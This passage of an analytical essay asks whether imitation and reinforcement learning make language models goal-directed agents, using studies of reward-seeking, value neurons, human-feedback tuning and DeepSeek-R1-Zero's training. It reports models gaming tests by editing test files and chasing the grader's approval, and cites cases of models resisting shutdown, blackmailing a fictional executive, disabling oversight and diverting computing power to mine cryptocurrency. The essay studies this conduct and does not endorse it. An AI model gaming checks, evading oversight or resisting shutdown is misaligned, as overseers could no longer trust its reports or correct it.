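In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack, meaning to score well by unintended means. According to Højmark and colleagues, rewarding this behaviour also made models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. But training could also spread misbehaviour without giving models any interest in the grader, for instance by making them more willing to break rules in general.

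Højmark and colleagues tested their explanation on two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to reward hack by editing the test files to pass programming tests. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, another language model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned this cheating, so the increase suggests something broader than a habit of editing test files, though the effect in Kimi K2.5 was small.

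Imitation training can produce the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to reproduce selected examples of grader-pleasing behaviour. When the grader's preference conflicted with the users', this model shifted by 81 points towards the grader on short tasks. Reward-seeking therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning caused it. However, the researchers chose these examples deliberately, whereas the tendency in o3 grew during training meant to improve its abilities.

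### Signs of reward inside the network

A model might also carry information about its chance of success without acting to improve that chance. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from a network's activity whether it would solve a mathematics problem correctly, even before it had written anything. Less than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer were enough for a moderately good prediction. Xu and colleagues call these "value neurons".

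They then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero. In one model, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. In a test on one layer, performance on mathematics fell sharply while recall of facts hardly changed.

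Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may just be unusually active. Even if the neurons do track success, that doesn't make success a goal, just as a weather forecaster can estimate the chance of rain without wanting rain. The experiments also have a smaller version of the CoinRun problem. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the results don't show whether a neuron tracks being correct or being marked correct.

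According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When they altered the model's activity to weaken its representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. This is more direct evidence than the predictions of value neurons alone, because it suggests that the model was using the representation to get reward.

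However, models do not act on every preference they have. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent language models, though the study left out the newest ones because of cost. A model's stated preferences are therefore weak evidence about its goals unless they also change its behaviour.

### Having a goal that nobody can name

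Langosco and colleagues give a definition of goal-directed behaviour that does not require anyone to know the goal. Let τ be the path that a system takes. They consider many possible reward functions R, give each a prior probability P(R), and calculate how likely the path would be if the system pursued one of them:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R)

They compare this with p_device(τ), the probability of the same path if the system were a "device" that followed a fixed rule and pursued no goal. If p_agent is larger, the path looks goal-directed. Because the sum covers many goals, there can be overwhelming evidence that the system has some goal even when several goals remain possible.

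They tried this on a grid of squares. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves and did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun player. Their devices were also very simple and could respond only to the kind of square directly in front of them. A richer set of rules might have explained the efficient path equally well without a goal.

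So uncertainty about which goal a system has is not by itself evidence that it has none. The candidate goals in CoinRun lead to different predictions, and moving the coin and opening the wall tested which were right. It would count against the agent having a goal if every candidate failed as soon as conditions changed, or if each new test required a new exception. "Move right" passed the open-wall test, but it is a very thin goal and might be only a habit combined with skill at avoiding obstacles. The late copy of o3 is a stronger case because its behaviour changed when it got new information about what would earn reward.

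For the agency premise, this uncertainty is a reason for more concern. The engineers who trained the CoinRun player knew exactly what they had rewarded, and the player reliably collected the coin in its training levels. They could not have predicted from its score that it would run past the coin when they moved it.

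## A text predictor and the chatbot made from it

The CoinRun player learned by acting, so its moves determined which screens came next. A base model learns from text that people have already written, and its outputs during training don't change that text. Yet it can continue a letter of complaint or a villain's monologue in a way that reads as if its writer wanted something.

Companies usually use some reinforcement learning to turn base models into chatbots, so one can compare nearly the same network before and after training on rewards.

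### How a base model learns

Engineers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a training text contains "The nurse washed her hands". The network receives "The nurse washed her" and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the real next token. The loss is 1.61 if it gave "hands" a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. The training program then changes the network's connections slightly to reduce the loss.

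The next input is the real sentence, including "hands", even if the network's best guess was "car". Because the text is fixed in advance, the program can work on every position in a passage at once. The total loss for a passage is

L = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the real token at position t.

A fork in the text shows what this training does not teach. Suppose that a certain opening continues with a story in 60 per cent of texts and with a multiplication table in the other 40 per cent. The story is hard to predict and the table is easy. A system that could choose, and that aimed for a low total loss, would choose the table every time. But if the network gives the story a probability of p, its average loss at the fork is

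−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.6. The difficulty of the later text doesn't appear in the formula, because the network's answer doesn't affect which text it gets. Training therefore moves p towards 0.6 and never shifts it towards the easier passage.

### Butlin's case against base models

Butlin concludes that base models are not agents. In training, their outputs do not affect their later inputs, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects. He thinks the way people use these models obscures this. To write a paragraph, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. Each output now affects later inputs, and it would be useful to choose a word for what it makes possible later. But the network has never trained under these conditions. Butlin says it would need such training and some way to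 evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

He considers one complication, a method called beam search that some translation programs use. Suppose a translation can begin with "The", with probability 0.6, or "A", with probability 0.4. The best way to finish the sentence has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". A program that picks the likeliest word each time starts with "The" and produces a sentence with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search keeps several openings, compares the completed sentences, and finds the one that starts with "A", which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

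Beam search picks "A" because of what can follow it, which seems like sensitivity to instrumental value. Butlin replies that the program's output is the whole sentence, which it does not select for its effect on future inputs. This reply depends on where one output ends and the next begins, as his treatment of bandit learners did. He also can't dismiss beam search because engineers wrote the search procedure, since engineers also wrote the search in R-Max, which he counts as an agent. His best defence is that nothing outside the program responds between one word and the next, so the program is still selecting a single output.

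A base model might also learn to do something like beam search internally. In Butlin's view, even this would not be agency if it served only to predict the next word better.

He does think base models have part of what an agent needs. A model trained on dialogues might predict how a user would respond to each possible reply. If engineers added a way to rate the resulting conversations and used the ratings to choose replies, the chatbot would select its words for their consequences. A base model resembles R-Max's table of what follows what, without the table of rewards.

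### Looking ahead without steering

The argument needs qualifying, because training does shape a language model's early computations partly for their later usefulness. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which computes an internal state at each token and lets computations at later tokens read the earlier states. If the network predicts the tenth word badly, and that prediction drew on its state at the third word, training also adjusts the connections that produced that state. This influence passes through internal states, not through words the model has emitted, because the words in between come from the training text, whatever the model predicted.

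Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine investigated how much this matters in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). They gave two reasons why an early state might help with later words. The network might compute something that doesn't help with the next word because it will help later, which they call pre-caching, or the information that helps with the next word might also help later, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained some models with a "myopic" method that stops errors on later words from adjusting earlier states. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task that rewarded preparation. On ordinary text, the results fitted breadcrumbs better, though pre-caching increased with model size.

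Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more striking case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Like the Sokoban network's route-planning, this plan affects what the system does.

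But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a tuned chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether next-word training alone would have produced the plan. It might have, because poets often choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, and a network that guesses the rhyme early can predict the rest of the line better. Training on fixed text can therefore favour looking ahead, but not trying to influence what comes next.

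### Whether accurate prediction is a goal

Dung disagrees with Butlin about base models. Under his generous test, taken from Dennett, sufficiently complex base models have the goal of predicting text accurately, because attributing that goal to them is the best way to predict what they do. He does not think this makes them agents in every respect, since without additions they lack autonomy and efficacy, two of his other dimensions of agency.

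A pocket calculator fails this test because it does not seek out any state, and neither does a base model at the fork, so it is hard to see why the model passes. The model gives the story a probability of 0.6 and does nothing to bring about the easier text. Saying that its goal is accurate prediction helps us guess its outputs, but only in the way that saying a calculator aims at correct sums helps us guess the calculator's.

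Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, took the opposite view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that next-token prediction is not a real goal because it does not change the world or affect which tokens arrive. He also argued that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, and that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

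Sutton's point about influence is sound for base models, and the fork illustrates it. His contrast between predicting people and predicting events is weaker, because people write about events. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that next-token prediction on varied text may lead a network to learn models of actions and their effects. It cites Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, whose internal activity came to represent the board. The best-known version learned from random legal moves, so it could track a game without learning to win. According to the survey, however, standard training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or long interactions.

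Even if a text predictor had a good model of the world, that would not refute Sutton's main claim, since knowing what an action leads to is different from preferring the result. But most language models that people use have also been trained on rewards after learning to predict text, and his argument about prediction does not establish what that training adds.

### Imitating people who have goals

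A base model might have no goal of its own and still reproduce the goals of the people who wrote its training text. For example, a tenant's letter about a broken boiler might mention a sick child, then the landlord's legal duty, then a deadline for repairs. The tenant includes each of these to get the boiler fixed, so a network that represents this aim can predict the letter better than one that only tracks common phrases.

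The forum post *Role Architectures* argues that language models learn to model the thinking behind text, but not the thinking of any one person. They learn from writers of many professions, moods and purposes, and can readily play any of these roles, including dangerous ones. If so, the prompt determines which goal the model's text pursues. The same model will continue a tenant's letter or the landlord's reply equally well, without favoring either side.

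The imitation can still do harm. If someone connects the model to an email account and prompts it with a character who will do anything to avoid dismissal, the emails it sends are real. But the aim would disappear when the prompt changed, whereas the risk arguments usually concern systems whose aims persist across situations.

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* says that both kinds of training help produce goals. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "implicit agency" to mean goal-directed behaviour that designers did not specify. In explicit agency, by contrast, engineers put a model in a visible loop that prompts it to continue until it finishes a task. According to LawZero, training on human text teaches a model what goal-directedness looks like and passes on some particular goals, both good and bad. People generally don't want to die, for instance,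 and researchers have observed models resisting shutdown. LawZero says reinforcement learning then strengthens these tendencies and makes the model behave more like a coherent agent.

As evidence, LawZero cites experiments in which chatbots blackmailed a fictional executive or disabled oversight, and an Alibaba agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. These cases can't show how much each kind of training contributed, because the systems had been through more than next-word training. LawZero acknowledges that the studies generally identify signs of implicit agency without tracing its source, and that some set-ups were contrived. In one of these, the prompt included an instruction to pursue the goal "at all costs". LawZero also has a rival design to promote, Scientist AI, whose core is trained to estimate whether statements are true. LawZero's two-stage account is a reasonable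 hypothesis that these examples don't test.

### Why an imitator may be a poor agent

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2024) explains more exactly what imitation lacks, describing two ways a predictor can fail when someone uses it as an agent.

The first arises when the people in the training data acted on information that the data leave out. Suppose doctors order a scan when they feel a lump, but their notes record only the scan. A model trained on the notes may order a scan for a patient who has no lump. It may then treat its own order as evidence of a lump and recommend surgery. Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

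The second failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, is easier to see in a small calculation. Suppose a game has a safe and a bold opening. The safe opening wins 70 per cent of the time, whatever the player does next. The bold opening wins if the player then makes the right second move and loses otherwise. In the training records, people choose each opening half the time, and after the bold one they make the right second move half the time.

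Now ask a model trained on these records to continue a game that the player goes on to win. Its probability of choosing the bold opening is

P(bold | win) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.42

After the bold opening, the model always makes the right second move, because every winning game with that opening contains it. The model would therefore win every time it played the bold opening, yet it plays the safe one in 58 per cent of games, as though an ordinary person were going to make the second move.

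Douglas and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own actions fixes both failures. In the example, each round of training uses only the games the model played in the previous round, and the model is always asked for a win.

| Records used for training | Chance of the bold opening | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Games between people | 42% | 82.5% |
| The model's first set of games | 51% | 85% |
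| Its second set | 59% | 88% |
| Its third set | 68% | 90% |

In each round, the model still predicts moves in a fixed record. But the record now contains the consequences of the model's own moves, so the bold opening becomes more likely because of what the model does after it. This is close to reinforcement learning and plausibly meets Butlin's conditions.

The result supports the comparison the agency premise depends on, because it gives a reason, independent of any definition, to expect more effective goal pursuit after feedback than after imitation alone. But the difference in this example is one of degree. The people won 60 per cent of their games, and even the pure imitator won more often than that when asked to win.

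### Tuning on human feedback

A base model makes an awkward assistant. If its input is a question about the capital of France, it may continue with more quiz questions, because many web pages do. Engineers usually begin by training it on examples of good replies, which is more imitation. They then tune it on human feedback, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
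2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r. It treats the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices.
3. The chatbot writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The reward model is reliable only for replies somewhat like those that people compared. Left unchecked, the chatbot could drift towards strange text that happened to score well. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that started this stage:

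reward = r − β ln(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability the chatbot now gives the reply, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The chatbot with the highest average reward gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β).

Suppose the starting model gives a vague reply 90 per cent of the time and a helpful one 10 per cent of the time, and that the vague reply scores 0 and the helpful one scores 2.

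| Strength of the penalty (β) | Chance of the helpful reply after ideal tuning |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |

The formula also implies that a reply with zero probability before tuning has zero probability afterwards, so this kind of tuning shifts probability among replies the model could already write. This fits Alex Turner's view that reinforcement learning mostly organises abilities a network already has.

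Reinforcement learning can still train the model to choose a word for what it leads to. Each word the chatbot writes becomes part of its next input, and the reply is scored only when it is complete. An opening such as "There are three likely causes" has little value alone, but reinforcement learning can strengthen it because it can lead to a well-organised answer. If each word counts as an action, the tuned chatbot meets Butlin's conditions.

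The chatbot's horizon may be short, though. If training scores each reply separately, what the user writes afterwards doesn't affect that reply's score. Suppose a user reports a fault without saying which machine it affects. Asking might lead to the right answer two messages later, but a reward model that gives confident advice higher scores will score a guess above the question. Across the conversation, this chatbot resembles the learner with a discount factor of 0, which valued each choice only by its immediate reward.

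*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), by Margaret Li and colleagues, measured how tuning affects a model's ability to predict text. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. On nine collections of text, models tuned on human feedback consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, which included Llama 2 and OLMo. The general pattern remained after further training on the same text.

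LawZero cites this trade-off as a sign that reinforcement learning turns models into agents that strategise to achieve goals. The perplexity results alone don't support that, because a chatbot that answered everything in the same polite style would also predict news reports badly, whether or not it had goals. Li and colleagues' proposed explanation is more relevant. They found that tuned models tend to repeat certain phrases across different replies to the same prompt, and suggest that these phrases act as a blueprint for the reply. If so, the models would be organising a whole answer rather than just picking one likely word after another, but that would not be evidence of an aim beyond the answer.

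### Chatbots and language agents

Engineers can also make a language model act by surrounding it with ordinary software that stores memories, prompts the model repeatedly and acts on its output. Philosophers call the result a language agent. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing language agents plausibly have beliefs, desires and even wellbeing. Butlin replied in *The agency in language agents*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it is not obvious that these systems are agents at all, since they choose outputs by querying a language model.

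According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university course slides on the debate, he nevertheless concludes that many of them are. The slides describe his test as whether a system modifies itself, in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to achieve them through multi-step interactions. A system can do this by adjusting its network's connections. A model may also adapt to information in its prompt while its connections stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. The slides report four verdicts.

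| System | Butlin's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tuning | Borderline | It depends on how systematic its in-context learning is |
| Chatbot tuned on human feedback | Agent, with a reservation | Rewards make its choice of tokens sensitive to later ones, but training covers one prompt at a time |
| Generative agents | Agents | Memory, reflection and listed goals let them learn which outputs help |
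| Reflexion | Clearly an agent | Its design extracts information about what works and uses it |

The generative agents are 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. At each step, a program gathers a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories into a prompt, and asks a language model what the character should do. The program then carries out that action in the town and stores what the character observes next. The model also rates memories for importance and periodically draws general conclusions from them. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event. Reflexion is a language agent that attempts a task, writes down what went wrong and reads its notes before trying again.

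These verdicts are more generous than Butlin's position in 2022, when he excluded base models outright. An untuned chatbot is now a borderline case. The generative agents and Reflexion qualify through memory and repeated attempts, without needing new rewards to change the network's connections. On this test, a system can therefore become an agent through training on rewards or through the software around its model. That weakens the special link between reinforcement learning and the agency premise, since a company could build an agent without training its model further.

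Imitation training may still not be enough. The Smallville program used gpt-3.5-turbo, a chatbot model that OpenAI had already tuned, and some of the characters' persistence may come from that tuning. To find out, one would have to run the same program with the base model and see whether the party still took place.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give a stricter account in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They require an agent's history, adaptable abilities and environment to influence both its actions and its goals, and its actions and goals to influence those factors in turn. They conclude that current language models are not agents, but that combining generative agents with modules for using tools might produce one. The Smallville characters show why the requirement about goals matters. A character's memories can change what it does about the party, but its designers fixed its goals,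 and its reflection works only on memories.

Butlin himself denies that such goals are desires. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds but sees no value in doing so. His state drives his behaviour but seems too isolated from everything else he cares about to be an ordinary desire. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin adds two conditions. A system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent, which the Smallville characters fail to do. It must also use them in practical reasoning, so that its choice of action counts as a success or failure depending on whether the action serves the objective.

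The condition about practical reasoning is relevant to AI risk even for people who don't care whether machines have desires. Next-word training gives a model the function of predicting text. Butlin considers it an open empirical question whether a model has also acquired the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that would achieve it. Imitation and practical reasoning often produce the same words, because people who write about their goals usually make sensible choices. But where people with a certain goal tend to make the same mistake, a pure imitator should repeat it, while a system that reasons about the goal should avoid it. Rewarding the correct result favours avoiding the mistake, however rarely people do so.

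## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reinforcement learning on reasoning

A chatbot tuned on human feedback learns from a network's estimate of what people prefer. Mathematics problems allow a simpler reward, because a short program can check the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company skipped the usual stage of imitating good replies and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, so R1-Zero shows what reinforcement learning alone can add to a text predictor.

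### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek put each question into a template with instructions to write the reasoning between two markers and then give the answer. The instructions did not suggest how to reason.

The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct. For programming competition problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to keep its reasoning between the markers.

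DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the answers, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs. It did not score the content of the reasoning either, so a bad argument that reached the right number earned the full reward. DeepSeek also chose not to give the model human solutions to imitate. It argues that these solutions often leave out checking and reconsidering, and that copying them can keep a model from finding better methods.

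Training took 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts.

The model's answers also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. DeepSeek's engineers contributed to this growth by doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, when both length and accuracy jumped. DeepSeek nevertheless attributes the growth solely to the model's own adaptation.

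As training went on, the model checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more. In DeepSeek's example, the model stops halfway through solving an equation, writes that it is having an "aha moment" and starts again.

R1-Zero did not necessarily invent this way of working. It had no examples of reasoning to imitate during reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek says that its base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematical reasoning, including answers that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted online. The tone of R1-Zero's reasoning is also poor evidence of agency. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while the later model R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek trained it on examples in a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style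 does not show human-like intelligence.

### How GRPO gives credit

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, is 0.433. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

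advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 for a correct answer and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training makes a token more likely to follow the preceding text if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are correct.

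| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each token in a correct answer | Advantage of each token in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare correct answer has a large effect, but if all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO also limits how much each update can gain from changing the model's probabilities, and it penalises drift from a reference model. This penalty was weak for R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its base model over the whole run.

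Giving every token the same advantage is crude, because a correct answer may contain a mistake that the model later fixes, and the tokens in that mistake also get 1.73. The older algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, so that different tokens can get different advantages. DeepSeek avoided this because the second network takes a lot of computation, and because it is hard to predict whether an unfinished answer will succeed when the model may later revise it.

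The crude method works because its errors tend to average out over many answers. Suppose the model can either guess, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time, or work through the problem, which succeeds 40 per cent of the time. At first it works through the problem in only 20 per cent of its answers, so its overall success rate is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.37. In a large group of answers, the words that begin a worked solution have an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.37, or about 0.65, while the words that begin a guess average about −0.16. Most worked solutions still fail, and each failure makes their opening words less likely, but the successes have a larger total effect. Training therefore makes these opening words more likely because reward tends to follow them, even though the words themselves earn none.

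### Whether the action is a token or an answer

This looks like the sensitivity to later reward that Butlin's instrumental view requires. But the verdict depends on what counts as one output.

If each token is an action, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a different reasoning model, defines actions and states this way. On this definition, early reasoning resembles the first move on the longer route in the two-state example. GRPO reinforces that reasoning much as Monte Carlo control would, and Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency.

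If the whole answer counts as one action, R1-Zero resembles the bandit learners that Butlin generally excludes. It chooses one answer from a vast number, receives a score, and then gets a new question that does not depend on what it wrote.

DeepSeek's formulas fit both descriptions. *DeepSeekMath* writes GRPO token by token, while *DeepSeek-R1* writes it in terms of the probability of a whole answer. Two features of the advantage, described in other sources, seem to favour the bandit description. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) adds that it is the same for every token in an answer.

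However, the two formulas have nearly the same effect. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18. Training can raise that figure only by making at least one of the three tokens more likely at its position.

Versions of GRPO differ in how much weight they give each token. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most software libraries now weight all tokens equally, and describes this as fairer for long reasoning. Such choices can affect how well a model learns, but it would be strange if they determined whether the model was an agent.

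The way R1-Zero produces an answer is better evidence. A program draws one token at a time from the network's probabilities, and the network has to continue from whichever token is drawn rather than select a whole answer. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to a token that begins factoring an equation and 0.3 to one that begins squaring both sides. It needs a good continuation for either, because the choice between them isn't settled until the draw.

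A single answer from R1-Zero involves many choices with the same structure as the choice between two doors in the two-state example. For instance, the model may calculate a number, check it against the original equation and find that it does not fit. What it should write next depends on the result of that check, which was not in its input when it began.

The number of possible answers is another difficulty for the bandit description. With only two plausible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible answers. R1-Zero would almost never write the same long answer twice, so it could not learn by recording the reward for each complete answer. It has to learn about parts that many answers share, such as openings and checks. A bandit learner can also generalise across similar answers, so this does not refute the bandit description. But R1-Zero learns what to write next, given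 the text so far.

Butlin could object that R1-Zero's output is the whole answer, as he said of translation programs that use beam search. But unlike beam search, R1-Zero commits to each token as it goes, so it can only correct a bad step by writing a correction after it. It has also learned from the rewards that followed its own sequences of tokens, whereas beam search is applied to a network that has learned only to predict the next word.

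The token description is therefore better supported, and R1-Zero meets Butlin's conditions for minimal agency while it writes an answer. But its environment is very limited, because only the model's own text changes until the answer is complete. From one question to the next, the bandit description is correct, as it is for a chatbot whose replies are scored separately. This training gives R1-Zero no incentive to pursue anything beyond the answer it is writing, and a system with so short a horizon gives the agency premise little support.

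### Steps that earn nothing

If each token is an action, most of R1-Zero's actions change nothing outside the text and earn no reward for correctness, because the checker scores only the final answer. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) investigates why reinforcement learning would produce such steps.

One account of reasoning adds a "thought state" and "thought actions" to the standard description of a learner and its environment. Thought actions change the thought state, but they don't affect the outside world or bring any reward. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far.

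Hanna and Corrado first prove that the best possible policy never thinks, which seems to count against thinking. They assume that reward loses value with every step of delay. The best policy can already select the best action without thinking, so thinking would only delay the reward. For example, if the best course of action is worth 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.9, thinking once before taking it reduces its value to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

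A learner that does not yet know what to do, however, can gain from thinking. Hanna and Corrado describe one on a row of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. It starts with two habits, each tied to a thought state. In the first state, it walks away from the goal and earns nothing. In the second, it walks towards the goal. Using the numbers above, a thought action that switches from the first state to the second is worth 0.54, compared with 0 for carrying on as before.

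After one round of learning, this learner switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer needs to switch when it is close to the goal, and after ten it has stopped thinking. Hanna and Corrado prove that learning of this kind will select a thought action only when it leads to a thought state in which the learner already has a better way of acting, so thinking depends on what the learner could do before training began.

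Hanna and Corrado tested this condition on eleven language models by asking for the sum of five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, none got more than 7.2 per cent right. When the prompt also contained the running totals, accuracy ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent. Intermediate text can therefore greatly improve what a model writes next. But the researchers supplied those totals, and the models had only the last addition left to do, so the experiment does not show that a model would write useful steps of its own. Hanna and Corrado also did not train these models by reinforcement learning.

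Their other experiment did include training. A small network learned to move around a grid of 25 squares by imitating a player that walked between two opposite corners. The player announced "A" before heading for the lower right corner and "B" before heading for the upper left, though the announcements had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado then rewarded the network only if it visited the lower right corner and then the upper left. The imitation data did not include this as a single task.

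The network learned the new task much faster when it could make the announcements than when the researchers blocked them. One trained copy wrote "A", walked to the lower right, wrote "B" and walked to the upper left. The blocked network still made some progress, because a few moves in one direction could also trigger the habit of walking to that corner. Networks that had not first learned by imitation failed to learn the task, with or without announcements.

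Writing "A" is a very clear case of a system producing an output for what it leads to. The output itself brings no reward and doesn't move anything. Reinforcement learning preserved it because the network walked to the right corner when it read "A" in its own record. The experiment also shows that the two kinds of training can teach different things. The network learned the skills and the labels that trigger them by imitation, and it learned from reward when to use them.

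R1-Zero's reasoning plausibly works in a similar way, with two differences. First, DeepSeek's rewards did not shrink as answers got longer, so thinking carried no penalty until the model reached the length limit. Second, the proof that an ideal policy never thinks assumes that a policy can store the best action for every situation. A real network can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token, and writing down intermediate results lets it do more. R1-Zero may therefore need to think even after ideal training. Hanna and Corrado leave the effect of limited capacity to future work.

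A sceptic might say that written reasoning is only visible calculation. AlexNet's early layers also compute intermediate results that are useful only because later layers use them, and training shapes those results too, but nobody would call them actions. If engineers could build a network large enough to do R1-Zero's reasoning internally and print only the answer, it might not qualify as an agent on Butlin's account, even though it would solve the same problems in the same way.

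Part of the reply is that the two kinds of intermediate result are learned differently. AlexNet's early layers are corrected directly from the label, but there is no correct next token for correcting R1-Zero's reasoning. The model has to try a step and continue from it, and training then uses the final score to favour the kinds of step that lead to successful answers. This is learning from consequences in Butlin's sense. Still, the sceptic is right that these consequences are almost entirely for the model itself. R1-Zero is an agent in roughly the way that a person doing sums on paper is one, and someone who thinks agency requires acting on a world that can resist will conclude that R1-Zero lacks it.

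### One attempt against many

Hanna and Corrado's theory implies that reinforcement learning can bring out only ways of acting that a model already has in some form. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

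A hypothetical example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model solves an easier problem in 20 per cent of its attempts and a harder one in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the easier problem in 90 per cent of attempts but never the harder one.

| | Average success with one attempt | Average success with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

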